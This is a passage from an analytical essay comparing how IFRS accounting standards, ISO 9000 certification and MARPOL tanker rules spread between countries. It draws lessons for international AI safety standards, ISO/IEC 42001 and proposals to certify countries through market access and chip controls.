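Foreign investment matters at least as much as trade in making a common standard valuable, because investors are the main readers of company accounts. But Ramanna and Sletten could find figures on investment between pairs of countries for only a small sample of mostly larger countries. They also measured the benefits that governments could expect, which may differ from the benefits countries received. De George and colleagues found rather limited evidence that IFRS brings unambiguous benefits. Early studies credited IFRS with cheaper capital and more foreign investment, but later ones concluded that it had not caused all of these gains. Countries may therefore have followed their partners in adopting IFRS for benefits that proved smaller than expected.

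Ramanna and Sletten's earlier paper, *Why do countries adopt International Financial Reporting Standards?* (2009), examined 102 countries outside the EU. It found no evidence that the amount of foreign trade or investment affected adoption, but a country was more likely to adopt if others in its region had done so. By contrast, the later paper found an effect of trade with adopters but not of neighbours' adoption.

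The two trade results are compatible, because a country can trade a lot without trading much with adopters. The regional results are harder to reconcile. The later study found no clear effect of nearby adopters, whether it measured nearness by shared borders or by average distance. Its regression also included trade with adopters, so the regional effect in the 2009 paper may have been partly a trade effect. Because the result changed so much between the two papers, the regional effect needs support from other data.

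Koning, Mertens and Roosenboom (2017), in *Drivers of institutional change around the world*, studied 168 countries from 2002 to 2012. They found that decisions by neighbouring countries and influential organisations drove adoption, while domestic conditions did not. Their results support the broad claim that countries influence one another, but not the claim that trade is the main channel. Koning's *The Financial Reporting Environment* (2014) contains an earlier version of this work, in which she tried to separate the effects of competition for trade and capital from those of learning, coercion and imitation, which she calls emulation. She found some evidence for all four, and emulation had a stronger effect than competition. Countries were also more likely to adopt if they took part in international expert communities or if close geographical or cultural neighbours had adopted.

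Other work suggests that dependence on outsiders affects adoption. *National Adoption of International Accounting Standards*, for example, found that countries' levels of foreign aid, imports and education all predicted adoption. Ramanna and Sletten control for World Bank influence only by recording whether the bank had published a report, a crude measure of pressure on a government that needs a loan. Coercion could explain some of the adoption by small, poor economies that their study attributes to network value.

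Together, these studies make it likely that countries' decisions affected one another. They are much less clear about to what extent countries adopted the standards to save their trading partners money, to please a lender or to resemble their neighbours.

### Countries that held back or adapted the standards

Ramanna's *Why do countries adopt IFRS?* lists six large economies that still required their own standards in 2007: Brazil, Canada, China, India, Japan and the United States. According to Becker and colleagues, Canada now evaluates each IFRS standard before adding it to its national rules, and Brazil approves standards one by one and can change them. Japan lets companies choose which standards to use. China and India have brought their own rules closer to IFRS but keep some differences.

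The United States tried to bring the two sets of rules together without giving up its own. FASB, the board that writes American accounting standards, first formally agreed to collaborate with the IASB in 2002, and the two boards updated their joint plans in 2008. But in July 2012, staff at the American securities regulator issued a report that in effect postponed adoption indefinitely. Foreign companies listed in the United States may use IFRS, but American companies may not. In comments quoted in CFO Thought Leader's *IFRS Why Global Standards Are Bad For America* (2019), Ramanna argued that if the country switched, it would lose its own expertise in writing standards and a set of rules that suited its regulators. He also believed that several competing standard-setters would produce better standards than one.

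China had a more specific reason to move towards IFRS. Foreign competitors were suing Chinese manufacturers for selling goods abroad below cost, and accounts based on an international standard would make the manufacturers' cost figures more credible. China still kept exceptions, including some on valuing assets at market prices and on reversing earlier write-downs, which suggests that an exporter can gain from a common standard without adopting all of it.

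How countries adopt a standard also affects who controls it later. Many developing countries automatically accept whatever the IASB issues. This saves their regulators work, but Becker and colleagues point out that it gives them few ways to object to a new rule, and that leaving would be hard because their own standard-setters could not easily take over again. The EU approves each standard separately and can remove parts of it, so it can threaten the IASB with a European version. The United States had considerable influence over IFRS while it was discussing convergence, even though it never adopted the standards for its own companies. The influence of the EU and the United States came more from their size and from keeping a veto than from adopting early.

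Becker and colleagues report that 144 jurisdictions required IFRS for companies listed on their own markets by 2020. The IFRS Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still puts the figure at "more than 140", so the spread appears to have levelled off. The spread was also uneven. *Why Do African Countries Adopt IFRS* counted only 18 full adopters among 55 African countries in 2015.

The foundation now has a second set of standards, on sustainability, which is at a much earlier stage. ESG Today's *IFRS Says 36 Jurisdictions Are Moving Towards Using ISSB Sustainability Reporting Standards* records over 20 jurisdictions in May 2024, 30 that November and 36 when it was published. The foundation's latest figure is 40. These totals include countries still taking steps towards the standards. Only 17 of the 36 had decided how they would use them.

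### The same test for AI standards

A similar study of AI would have to begin with one specific requirement, such as using an agreed method to test models for dangerous capabilities before release. Researchers could then score each country every year, with 0 for no adoption, 1 for endorsement, 2 for use, 3 for legal requirement and 4 for enforcement. The EU would count as one adopter of the AI Act, but its member states would count separately for a declaration that each government signs itself.

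The measure of exposure could follow Ramanna and Sletten's, with AI trade in place of all trade:

*exposure* = *share of a country's AI trade that is with countries already requiring the test*

Suppose a country buys 70% of its AI services from the United States, 20% from the EU and 10% from Britain. Its exposure is 0.2 if only the EU requires the test, and 0.9 if the United States does too. An exporting country would need a second figure based on its sales, because it gains when its customers' governments accept a test that its companies have already passed. Researchers should fix the trade shares at a date before the standard existed, so that adoption can't have changed them. That may be difficult, since there was little trade in frontier AI until recently. Total trade in digital services could be used instead, though it includes a lot that has nothing to do with AI.

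As in the accounting study, country effects would control for fixed differences between countries, and year effects for changes common to all of them. Other controls would need to cover new governments, pressure from lenders or allies, the presence of a national AI institute, and incidents that affected some countries more than others. An interaction with market size would show whether small economies again respond most.

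The data for such a study barely exist, since the EU was the only legal adopter that Paskov and colleagues knew of in 2024. With a single adopter, a country's exposure is just its AI trade with Europe, and no regression could separate the effect of the EU's standard from other effects of being close to Europe. Declarations have more adopters, but governments that sign on the same day haven't followed one another's decisions.

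Even when more countries have adopted, the numbers will be small enough that chance is hard to rule out. For example, six of 40 countries might adopt a standard within three years, where half of the 40 have high exposure and half have low. If four of the six had high exposure, that would look like a network effect, but four or more would have high exposure by luck about 33% of the time. Five or more would 9% of the time, so the result would pass the usual 5% test only if all six had high exposure. In Ramanna and Sletten's data, by comparison, the number of countries with no IFRS activity fell by 31 in five years.

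Researchers can make a later study of AI standards more reliable by recording adoption as it happens. Ramanna and Sletten had to use the dates on which IFRS took effect because they could not find the dates of most decisions to adopt it. For AI standards, someone could record both the decision date and the effective date, along with the level of adoption, any foreign text that a government copied and any later withdrawal. The first useful comparison will probably come when several countries outside the EU have made the same safety test compulsory in different years.

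## ISO management standards: supply chains, exporters and the AI version

Governments decided whether to adopt the international accounting standards, but companies made most of the decisions about ISO 9000, a family of standards for managing quality. Many adopted it because a foreign customer asked. ISO published the standards in 1987, and by 2005 they had reached more than 160 countries. ISO/IEC 42001 is the same type of standard for AI, so the history of ISO 9000 is evidence on whether customers could spread an AI standard between countries without waiting for governments.

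### What a certificate shows

To obtain an ISO 9000 certificate, a company documents how it carries out each activity that affects quality, from reviewing contracts and buying materials to inspecting finished goods. An outside auditor, called a registrar, checks that the documents meet the standard and that the company follows them. A national accreditation body decides which auditors are competent to do this. *Global Competition, Institutions, and the Diffusion of Organizational Practices* (Guler, Guillén and Macpherson, 2002) reports that the process took from nine months to more than two years and cost an average of $187,000 in 1996. A certificate typically lasts three years, with regular audits during that time.

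A German manufacturer that knows nothing about a supplier in Thailand can rely on the certificate instead of sending its own inspectors, as long as it trusts the auditor. But the certificate covers only the supplier's processes, and a company that follows its procedures exactly can still make mediocre products. Guler and colleagues reviewed research on the benefits of certification and found mixed results. Some studies linked it to better quality and better relations with suppliers, while others found no improvement in customer satisfaction or foreign sales.

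More than 100 countries had by then made ISO 9000 a national standard, but that didn't show how many companies used it. At the end of 1998, Britain had 58,963 certificates, Kenya had 416 and Nigeria had 20. Researchers therefore measure adoption by counting certificates. ISO collects the figures from certification bodies and has warned that its survey has probably missed some certificates and may have counted a few twice.

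### How the requirement travelled

ISO 9000 grew out of a 1979 British standard, and Britain had a long head start. In September 1993, Britain held 60% of the world's 46,571 certificates. By December 1998, the total had reached 271,847 and Britain's share had fallen to 22%. China went from 35 certificates to 8,245 over the same period.

Large buyers drove much of the adoption of ISO 9000. The EU built the standard into its rules for showing that products conform to European requirements, and American agencies such as the Department of Defense and NASA began to accept the certificates from their suppliers. A 1991 survey of large firms in the Netherlands, Germany, Greece, Spain and Switzerland found that more than half required certified supplies.

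According to the usual account, European firms certified first and then required the same of their suppliers, including those abroad. Other firms in the suppliers' countries then adopted the standard too, even if they did not export to Europe. Corbett (2006), in *Global Diffusion of ISO 9000 Certification Through Supply Chains*, broke this account into four conditions that all had to hold and tested each with a survey of more than 5,000 firms in nine countries. The results were consistent with at least part of the spread having passed from customers to suppliers.

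Guler and colleagues looked for the same pattern in national totals. Their data cover 85 countries from 1993 to 1998, which together held 98% of all certificates. For each country and year they calculated its exposure to certified trading partners by adding up, over all partners,

*certificates in the partner country* × (*share of trade with that partner*)²

Squaring the trade share gives extra weight to a country's main trading partners. If a country does 60% of its trade with a partner that has 10,000 certificates and 40% with one that has 1,000, its exposure is 0.6² × 10,000 + 0.4² × 1,000 = 3,760. With the shares reversed, it is 1,960.

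They also measured exposure to competitors. Two countries that sell and buy similar goods score high on this measure even if they never trade with each other, because their companies may be competing for the same customers. The regression included country effects, as in the accounting study. It also used the previous year's values, so that a country's new certificates could not have caused its exposure.

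The coefficients imply that a 10% rise in exposure to certified trading partners went with about 7% more certificates the following year, and the same rise in exposure to certified competitors went with 1.4% more. The increase was 3.6% for a 10% rise in foreign companies' investment as a share of GDP, and 4.5% for the same rise in government spending, which Guler and colleagues used as a rough measure of the state's power as a buyer. The number of technical publications, their measure of expertise, had no clear effect.

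The estimated influence of trading partners is probably too large. Exposure counts certificates, and the world total rose almost sixfold in the period, so exposure rose nearly everywhere. The regression allows for worldwide growth only through a steady trend, which falls from about 59% a year without the trade measures to about 7% with them and the other explanatory variables. Guler and colleagues conclude that certification spread through trade. However, anything that pushed companies everywhere to certify, but faster in some years than in others, could also look like the influence of trading partners. Unlike Ramanna and Sletten's study, this one had no year effects to rule that out.

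Another reason the result for competitors is less secure is that it depends on the statistical method. When Guler and colleagues reran the analysis with ordinary least squares, a simpler method that they consider less suitable for these data, trading partners and foreign investment still had significant effects, but competitors and government spending did not.

### Why some countries had so few certificates

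Differences between countries remained very large. In 2001 China had 57,783 certificates, second only to Britain, but it had just 45 per million people, compared with Britain's 1,135. Bangladesh had 38 certificates. Neumayer and Perkins (2004) tried to explain such gaps in *Uneven geographies of organizational practice*, using data on 130 countries from 1995 to 2001.

Their method has roughly the opposite strengths to that of Guler and colleagues. It includes year effects but no country effects, so lasting differences between countries could distort the results. It also includes each country's certificates per head in the previous year, which should absorb some of those differences. Because each year's figure affects the next, a lasting change has a larger effect in the long run than in its first year. The table converts their coefficients into percentages.

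| Change in a country | Certificates per head, first year | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| Exports to the EU and Japan, relative to GDP, rise by one standard deviation | +8% | +31% |
| Ten more telephone lines per 100 people | +15% | +68% |
| Manufacturing's share of GDP rises by 10 points | +11% | +45% |
| Secondary school enrolment rises by 10 points | +3% | +12% |
| Regulatory burden worsens by one point on a five-point scale | −8% | −27% |
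| Stock of foreign investment, relative to GDP, doubles | +3% | +10% |
| 60 years of European colonial rule after 1900, compared with none | about +6% | about +25% |

The last two results are weak, since they are significant only at the 10% level. Among developing countries alone, the colonial link was stronger and foreign investment was not quite significant even at that level. Neumayer and Perkins also found more certificates where workers were less productive, perhaps because inefficient companies had more to gain from reorganising. Government involvement in the economy had no clear effect, which casts some doubt on the earlier finding about government spending.

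In the threshold model, exports to Europe raise *b*, the value of matching partners, because customers there ask for the certificate. Low productivity raises *a*, the stand-alone benefit. Schooling lowers *c*, the cost of adoption, because documenting and monitoring a whole company's work takes trained staff. Two countries with equal exports to Europe can therefore adopt at very different rates.

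The trade result concerns exports to a few large markets, not to adopters in general. Japan was an odd choice of market because it had only 216 certificates per million people in 2001, and the abstract of the published version, Neumayer and Perkins (2005), mentions only exports to the EU. As with accounting, there is better evidence that one very large market encourages adoption elsewhere than that adoption spreads through a chain of small adopters. Unlike the accounting studies, Corbett's survey followed the standard from customers to their suppliers.

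### Whether exporters gained

If customers demand certificates, countries whose companies have them should sell more abroad. *The Impact of ISO 9000 Diffusion on Trade and FDI* (Clougherty and Grajek, 2006) tested this with trade and investment data that OECD countries reported for 1995–2002. In developing countries, more certificates led to more exports and more investment from abroad, but in developed countries they had no effect. One plausible reason is that buyers already have other reasons to trust a Swiss supplier, such as its reputation and the country's courts, but know much less about a supplier in a country with weak institutions.

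It is hard to tell whether certification increases exports or exporting leads companies to certify. Companies that already sell to Europe have the most reason to certify, so a country could have many certificates because it exports a lot. *International Standards and International Trade* (Clougherty and Grajek, 2012) addresses this problem in a larger study of trade among 91 countries in 1995, 2000 and 2005.

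The usual model of trade, in which two countries trade more if their economies are large and less if they are far apart, can be extended to include three effects of ISO 9000. Certificates in the exporting country may signal quality. Certificates in the importing country may help foreign companies learn what buyers want, or hurt them by adding compliance costs. Certificates in both may serve as what Grajek (2004), in *Diffusion of ISO 9000 Standards and International Trade*, calls a "common language", since companies can read each other's documentation.

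To deal with reverse causation, Clougherty and Grajek used ISO 14000, a related series of environmental management standards. The same national institutions support both kinds of certificate, so countries with many of one tend to have many of the other. Earlier research had found that a country's ISO 9000 certificates predicted its ISO 14000 certificates, but that its dependence on exports did not. They therefore used ISO 14000 certificates to predict the number of ISO 9000 certificates, and tested whether the predicted number was related to trade. In principle, this leaves out certificates that companies obtained because they were already exporting. Clougherty and Grajek also looked at changes within each pair of countries over time, which removes fixed influences such as a shared language.

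In the simpler versions of the model, certificates in the importing country appeared to help foreign exporters, but this effect disappeared or became negative after the correction. The gain from an exporting country's own certificates remained, but it was small. For almost every country, a 10% increase in certificates raised exports by an average of about 0.6%.

The method assumes that ISO 14000 certificates are linked to trade only through ISO 9000. This is doubtful, because multinationals trade a lot, and Neumayer and Perkins report that countries with more investment by multinationals also have more ISO 14001 certificates, the main type in the ISO 14000 series. The correction probably reduces the problem of reverse causation without removing it.

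### Countries that lost sales

For an exporting country, the effect of a partner's certificates depended on how many it had itself. In the study's preferred version, a 1% increase in the importing country's certificates changes exports to it by

*p* + *q* × ln(*H*)

percent, where *H* is the number of certificates per million people in the exporting country, and *p* and *q* are positive. The logarithm is negative when *H* is below 1, so the whole expression can be negative too. It reaches zero at about 0.31 certificates per million, or three certificates in a country of 10 million people. Some countries were below that level in 1995 and 2000, but by 2005 all of them had passed it.

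That calculation looks at two countries in isolation. When a country and its partner both certify, their companies may trade more with each other and less with everyone else. Once Clougherty and Grajek allowed for this, roughly half of the 91 countries lost exports on average when their partners gained certificates. All of these were developing countries or countries moving away from central planning. The table shows the study's predictions for a 10% increase in Australia's 2005 number of certificates.

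| Partner | Australia's exports to it | Its exports to Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | +1.6% | +1.0% |
| United States | +1.0% | +0.4% |
| Mexico | +0.4% | −0.3% |
| Guatemala | −0.6% | −1.2% |

Total world trade still increased. Of the 30 countries that gained most from their partners' certificates, 22 were European. The other eight were Australia, Canada, Hong Kong, Israel, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore and South Korea. The United States gained less.

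Clougherty and Grajek see some support here for the complaint that Europe used ISO 9000 to protect its own market. European countries strongly influenced the standard, and each has its own vote in ISO, while the United States has one. But the trade figures cannot show intent. In this model, any country with many certificates gains when its partners certify, and European companies had started first. South Africa, which already had 1,007 certificates in 1993, more than twice as many as Japan, gained more than other developing countries. The advantage seems to have come more from having many certified companies, which an early start made easier, than from having written the rules.

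In the threshold model, *u* was the business that a country could win by staying out. For ISO 9000, *u* was negative for many countries, because staying out meant losing customers. Suppose a standard costs 3 to adopt and has no stand-alone benefit, and adopters gain nothing from matching each other. A country that stays out loses 4*w* in sales, where *w* is the share of its partners that have adopted, so it adopts once *w* exceeds 75%. It is then worse off by 3 than if the standard had never existed, but it would lose even more by dropping out. The number of certificates can therefore grow rapidly even when a standard makes many of its adopters poorer.

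### ISO/IEC 42001 and the safety of a model

ISO and IEC published the AI version in December 2023, for organisations that develop, provide or use AI systems. It requires them to set an AI policy, assign responsibility for it, assess their systems' risks and possible effects on people and society, decide how to deal with those risks, monitor results and correct failures. As with ISO 9000, an outside auditor can check compliance and issue a certificate. In the terms used earlier, it is a risk-management standard rather than an evaluation standard.

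A frontier developer could meet these requirements and still release a dangerous model. A company might decide to test whether its models can help with cyberattacks, write down a method and a threshold, run the test, record the result and have a manager sign it off. An auditor can confirm that each step took place. But a foreign government cannot learn from the certificate whether the test was hard enough, whether the testers tried seriously to bring out what the model could do, or whether the threshold was low enough. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could all hold the same certificate even though their policies on cyber thresholds are very different.

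Timing adds to the problem because a frontier developer may release several models during the life of a three-year certificate, each with abilities that the previous one lacked. An ISO 9000 audit works well for a factory that makes the same part in the same way for years.

The certificate can still be useful. Companies have broken promises to publish safety frameworks, and an outside auditor who asks for records of tests and incidents makes it harder for a company to keep a policy only on paper, though this depends on the auditor. Guler and colleagues acknowledge that some companies may have adopted ISO 9000 as a symbol without changing how they worked, and they could not distinguish those companies from the rest in their data.

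Certificate counts would also be a poor guide to which countries have made frontier AI safer. A country with 500 certified software companies might have no frontier developer among them, while a single certificate could cover a company whose models people use worldwide. A better measure would be the share of frontier developers that are certified and what each certificate covers, since an organisation can limit certification to certain products or departments.

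### Whether buyers would spread an AI standard

AI certification could well follow several of the patterns seen with ISO 9000. Countries that already have auditors and accreditation bodies for other management standards can add an AI certificate more cheaply, as they did with ISO 14000. Small AI companies in poorer countries could gain from a certificate that foreign customers recognise, but those that could not afford one might lose sales, as companies in Guatemala probably did. These predictions are inferences from the older standards.

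Most customers have less bargaining power in frontier AI, however. Carmakers and government departments could impose ISO 9000 because each had hundreds of suppliers competing for its orders, whereas frontier AI has a handful of developers and millions of customers. A hospital in Portugal can insist on a certificate from the local company that builds its appointment system, but not easily from the American developer whose model it uses. Customer pressure is therefore more likely to spread ISO/IEC 42001 among companies that build products on frontier models than among the models' developers. Governments and the largest banks may be exceptions, because they buy enough to influence developers.

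Buyers also have less reason to ask for the kind of safety that matters most here. A manufacturer checks its brake supplier because faulty brakes would hurt its own business. A bank buying an AI service will want to know about errors, leaks of customer data and interruptions, but it has little commercial interest in whether the same model could help a stranger attack a power station in another country. That harm falls mostly on others, so companies have the same free-riding problem. Supply chains can spread a standard widely, but mainly when it covers what customers want for themselves.

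Cross-border acceptance of certificates has a similar limit. A buyer who accepts a foreign ISO certificate is trusting the auditor and the body that accredited the auditor. A government that wants to reuse another country's findings about a frontier model also needs the test results, produced by a method both countries accept, for the version of the model its own citizens will use.

ISO/IEC 42001 gives researchers far more cases to study than standards that governments adopt, because thousands of companies may have to decide whether to certify. Researchers could ask companies in the same country when they obtained a certificate, whether a customer had required it and where that customer was. If companies with customers in markets where certification was already common adopted first, and their own suppliers followed, that would be much better evidence of network effects than a rising national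 total. The evidence would still concern how organisations manage AI, not whether frontier models had passed a common safety test.

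## Oil tanker rules and AI certification proposals: using market access to win adopters

Until the 1950s, oil tankers washed out their tanks with sea water after a delivery and pumped the oily mixture overboard. About 0.4% of the cargo clung to the tanks, which came to some 400 tons for an average tanker and more than a million tons a year for the world's fleet. Mitchell (1995) explains in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean* that captains dumped the waste at sea because it was the cheapest way to get rid of it. The oil came ashore far from the ship's owner and its customers, so the commercial pressure that later spread ISO 9000 did little to stop them.

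Governments faced a free-riding problem. A country that made its own ships stop discharging oil would bear the whole cost, while oil from other countries' ships kept washing up on its beaches. Countries with large shipping industries had little interest in regulating them, which left countries that wanted clean coasts with little power over foreign ships. User states are in a similar position to those coastal countries, since most of the frontier AI models that could harm them come from companies they don't regulate.

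### From discharge limits to equipment

Governments first tried to limit what tankers discharged. MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, adopted limits from a 1969 agreement largely unchanged, according to the OSCE. Within 50 miles of a coast, a tanker may discharge only ballast water that leaves no visible trace of oil. Farther out, it may discharge up to 60 litres of oil per mile. Over a whole voyage, it may discharge no more than 1/15,000 of its cargo capacity, or less than seven tons for a tanker that carries 100,000 tons. Full compliance would have ended almost all pollution from these discharges.

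But an aircraft or a naval patrol usually had to catch the ship discharging oil. Even then, only the flag state, where the ship was registered, could prosecute a breach of the 60-litre limit. Inspectors in oil-exporting countries could detect a breach of the voyage limit, because a tanker that arrived with clean tanks had almost certainly dumped its waste on the way. But those countries may have had little reason to prosecute ships that had come to load their oil.

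MARPOL therefore also required equipment. Segregated ballast tanks keep ballast water from mixing with oil in the cargo tanks. Crude oil washing cleans the cargo tanks with oil instead of sea water. Large tankers built before 1980 needed one or the other, those built from 1980 to 1982 needed segregated tanks, and later ones needed both. The oil rules came into force only in October 1983, so anyone building a tanker in 1980 had to plan for a requirement that was not yet binding.

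Most shipping states objected to segregated ballast tanks, which added $5 million to the price of a tanker and $1,500 to the cost of each voyage. Careful operation under the discharge limits, by contrast, could save $17,000 worth of oil per voyage. The states agreed to the tanks largely to avoid an American proposal for double hulls, which would have cost even more. The United States could also act through its own ports. A US Coast Guard impact statement assessed a plan to extend the country's segregated-ballast rules for large new tankers to foreign ships carrying oil to or from the United States.

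### What a port inspector could see

An inspector in any port can check whether a tanker has separate ballast tanks. The port's government can then prosecute the owner or detain the ship until it no longer threatens the environment, without the flag state's help. MARPOL also requires its members to treat ships from non-member countries no more favourably than their own. A country that stays out can still excuse its shipowners from the rule, but the exemption doesn't apply in members' ports. In the threshold model, this reduces *u*, the business that a country can win by staying out.

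*Regime design matters* (Mitchell, 1994) compared compliance with the two kinds of rule. Both applied to the same countries over the same period and gave shipping companies strong financial reasons to cheat, yet compliance with the equipment rule was "dramatically higher". Mitchell credits four features of the equipment rule: violations were easy to see, the penalties were credible, governments could use inspection systems they already had, and the equipment prevented violations instead of just deterring them.

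This is stronger evidence than a comparison between two treaties would be, because differences between countries or periods cannot explain the result. But it concerns compliance by shipowners, not the order in which countries adopted the rule, so it can't show that one country's port controls persuaded the next to introduce them.

The sea remained polluted despite high compliance with the equipment rule. The OECD cites a study that put illegal discharges from ships' routine operations at more than eight times the Exxon Valdez oil spill every year. That figure covers ship operators in general, so it doesn't measure how well the tanker rule worked, but it shows that ships with inspectable equipment can still pollute where nobody is watching.

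Nearly every country with a stake in shipping has joined the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that oversees MARPOL. The Atlantic Council's *The deterioration of the global maritime order* (2025) counts 176 members. Apart from Taiwan, which China keeps out of the UN system, the only non-members are landlocked countries that are very poor, very small or both. However, joining the IMO is a much weaker form of adoption than enforcing its rules.

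### How a port rule could tip

Barrett argues that trade penalties on countries outside a treaty can turn the decision to join into a tipping game, even though protecting the environment remains a free-riding problem. In *The Paris Agreement*, Barrett includes ocean shipping among the areas where countries could use treaties of this kind.

Tanker owners have a financial reason to fit segregated tanks once the ports that require them account for enough of a ship's earnings. Suppose the tanks cost an owner $6 million over a ship's life, and the ship would earn $20 million if every port admitted it. If the ports that require the tanks account for 20% of those earnings, an owner who doesn't fit them loses $4 million, which is less than the tanks cost. At 40%, the loss is $8 million, so the owner fits them. The ship can then enter any port, which makes the rule easier for other governments to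 adopt. The first port to require the tanks may have to turn away ships it needs, but most of the fleet already complies by the time a thirtieth port adopts the rule.

Barrett worked out a similar tipping point for the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as CFCs. It bans trade in these chemicals between members and non-members. Ruhr University Bochum's *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021) sets out the model. In simplified notation, there are *N* countries, of which *z* others have joined. Joining has a net cost of *k*, and trade with each partner is worth *t*. A country that joins loses its trade with the *N* − *z* − 1 countries still outside, and one that stays out loses its trade with the *z* members. It therefore joins when

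*tz* − *t*(*N* − *z* − 1) > *k*

or, rearranged, when

*z* > (*N* − 1)/2 + *k*/(2*t*)

If there are 11 countries, joining costs each one 2, and trade is worth 1 per partner, a country joins once at least seven of the other ten have. If trade is worth only 0.1 per partner, the threshold is 15, more than the number of possible partners, so no country joins. A port rule should need fewer early adopters than a trade ban before other countries follow, because early adopters lose only the cargo that non-compliant ships would have carried.

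Even if a tipping point exists, countries may not reach it. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, conclude that linking trade to a shared benefit produces a coordination game "at best". In such a game, countries can settle on everyone joining or on nobody joining.

The Montreal Protocol did get past this point. According to *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008), its members never had to impose the trade restrictions because the threat was enough. The circumstances were unusually favourable, since the companies that made the harmful chemicals were also the best placed to sell the replacements.

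### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes using market access in the same way for AI. An International AI Organization (IAIO) would set minimum standards with national regulators and check whether each country had written them into law and could enforce them. It would certify countries rather than companies. Members would refuse imports whose supply chains contained AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries specialised chips.

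In one version, countries would have to license the development and release of models trained with more than about 10²⁴ computing operations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. National regulators, rather than international inspectors, would deal with the companies. Trager and colleagues prefer this because countries with leading developers fear that international inspections would leak their secrets to rivals.

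Members could also make certification depend on a country writing the import and export restrictions into its national law. Punishing a country that breaks an agreement usually takes political will, and many governments leave it to others. Under this rule, a government would have to change its own law to avoid imposing the restrictions. But Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the departure of a few key markets might quickly set off a cascade of exits, like Granovetter's reverse bandwagon.

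The IMO is one model for the IAIO, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is another. ICAO audits how well each country oversees its aviation industry and publishes the results, but leaves enforcement to governments. The American regulator can bar all of a country's airlines from the United States if that country's oversight falls short. China recognises foreign flight crew licences only if they meet ICAO's minimum standards. Governments can also stop flights in response to a particular danger, as Britain did in 2015 with flights to and from Sharm el-Sheikh after a plane that had taken off from the Egyptian resort crashed in the Sinai desert.

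The third is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering. It examines a country's laws and separately assesses whether the authorities achieve 11 practical outcomes. Countries with weak controls go on a "black" or "grey" list. The second assessment matters because a government can pass a law to get off a list and then never prosecute anyone. If an AI organisation assessed only legislation, its assessments would have the same weakness as Ramanna and Sletten's accounting scores.

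Audits and penalties give governments a reason to comply, but they aren't by themselves evidence that flying became safer or money laundering rarer. Trager and colleagues attribute much of aviation safety to national regulators, airlines and airports working together, not directly to ICAO. They also cite a study by Hoffman and others, which found that most of the international treaties it examined had failed to achieve their aims. It also found that treaties with enforcement provisions linked to trade or finance were the most likely to succeed. This finding supports the proposal, although governments may attach such provisions mainly to treaties they already intend to honour.

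### No harbour for a model

A tanker has to enter a harbour to deliver its cargo, but a company in Kenya can use an American model over the internet without anything passing through customs. Kenya's government could ban banks and public agencies from buying the service, or order internet providers to block it, but a determined individual could probably still reach it. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods.

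The Montreal Protocol's members also had to decide how far their trade restrictions should reach. Barrett reports that they banned trade in ozone-depleting chemicals and in products containing them. They also intended to ban products made using the chemicals, but dropped the idea after experts judged it unworkable.

| Restricted trade | Ozone example | Outcome in the Montreal Protocol | AI equivalent |
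|---|---|---|---|
| The thing itself | CFCs | Banned | Access to a model from an uncertified country |
| Products that contain it | A refrigerator with CFCs inside | Banned | Software with the model built in |
| Products made using it | A circuit board cleaned with CFCs | Considered and dropped | A car that engineers designed with the model's help |

If the import rule of the proposed International AI Organization (IAIO) covered whole supply chains, it would extend to goods that an AI model helped design. Trager and colleagues point out that companies can mark digital files to show where they came from, but a finished car carries no trace of the model that helped design it. A workable rule would probably have to cover only software with the model built in.

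Importers would also find it harder to refuse a model than a ship. An importer that turns away one tanker can buy oil from another, but a country that refuses American models loses access to most frontier models. Barrett argues that penalties are less credible when they hurt the country that imposes them. The threat of refusal would therefore work better for a large market dealing with a small developer state than for a small user state dealing with the United States.

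Models with published weights are even harder to exclude, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it. An import rule could stop a bank from buying a product based on such a model, but it couldn't stop a criminal from downloading the model itself. Only the developer's own country can control the model before publication, and that country might have refused to join.

### What an inspector could check

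Segregated ballast tanks are visible and physically keep oil and water apart, whereas AI safety tests provide neither a visible feature to inspect nor a physical safeguard. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, report that small changes to a test's wording can greatly alter a model's score. They also quote Britain's AI institute as saying that evaluations could not yet certify a system as safe.

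The IAIO would certify countries, so it would not have to judge each model itself. Its auditors could check whether a regulator had enough qualified staff, had licensed every large data centre and had ever penalised a company. These checks are more like FATF's than like a port inspection. They would expose a country that did nothing, but a regulator could pass them all and still approve a dangerous model.

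The amount of computing power used in training is easier to check, and regulators could compare a developer's declared plans with the hardware it used. Like a requirement for ballast tanks, a computing threshold lets governments check compliance with a rule in place of the outcome they want, but it is a much cruder substitute. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would start regulating at thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range.

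### Chips and cloud access as inducements

Advanced chips cross borders as physical goods, and few companies can make them. Scholefield and colleagues cite research describing computing power as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". Roughly the same properties made oil tankers easy to control. A country that wanted to train frontier models would have a strong reason to seek certification if it couldn't buy the chips without it. Data centres could also refuse to serve unlicensed developers. Cloud access gives members more lasting control than chip sales, because a data centre can cut off a customer at any time, while a seller can't take back a chip.

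This leverage weakens as training gets cheaper. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart et al., 2023) cites estimates that the computing cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today could be matched for $1 million in four years. Denying a country chips might delay its access to a dangerous capability by several years but probably wouldn't prevent it.

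Certification might not be enough to get chips. Supplier countries also restrict exports for foreign policy reasons, and Trager and colleagues expect them to keep doing so. A government that can't count on getting the chips has less reason to accept the rules.

Adoption through chip controls would also be closer to coercion than to a network effect, because one supplier's demands could be enough to secure it. Import conditions work more like a network effect, because each additional market that imposes them makes not adopting the standard more expensive.

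### What trade law allows

Barrett thought the Montreal Protocol's restrictions conflicted with the principle of non-discrimination in the GATT, the main agreement on trade in goods, though no country had challenged them when he wrote in 1999. A ban on products from uncertified countries could face the same complaint. Access to a model over the internet is more likely to count as a service, covered by a separate agreement, the GATS. Both agreements allow exceptions for measures needed to protect human life, unless those measures discriminate arbitrarily. A country would have a better defence if it imposed the same requirements on its own developers.

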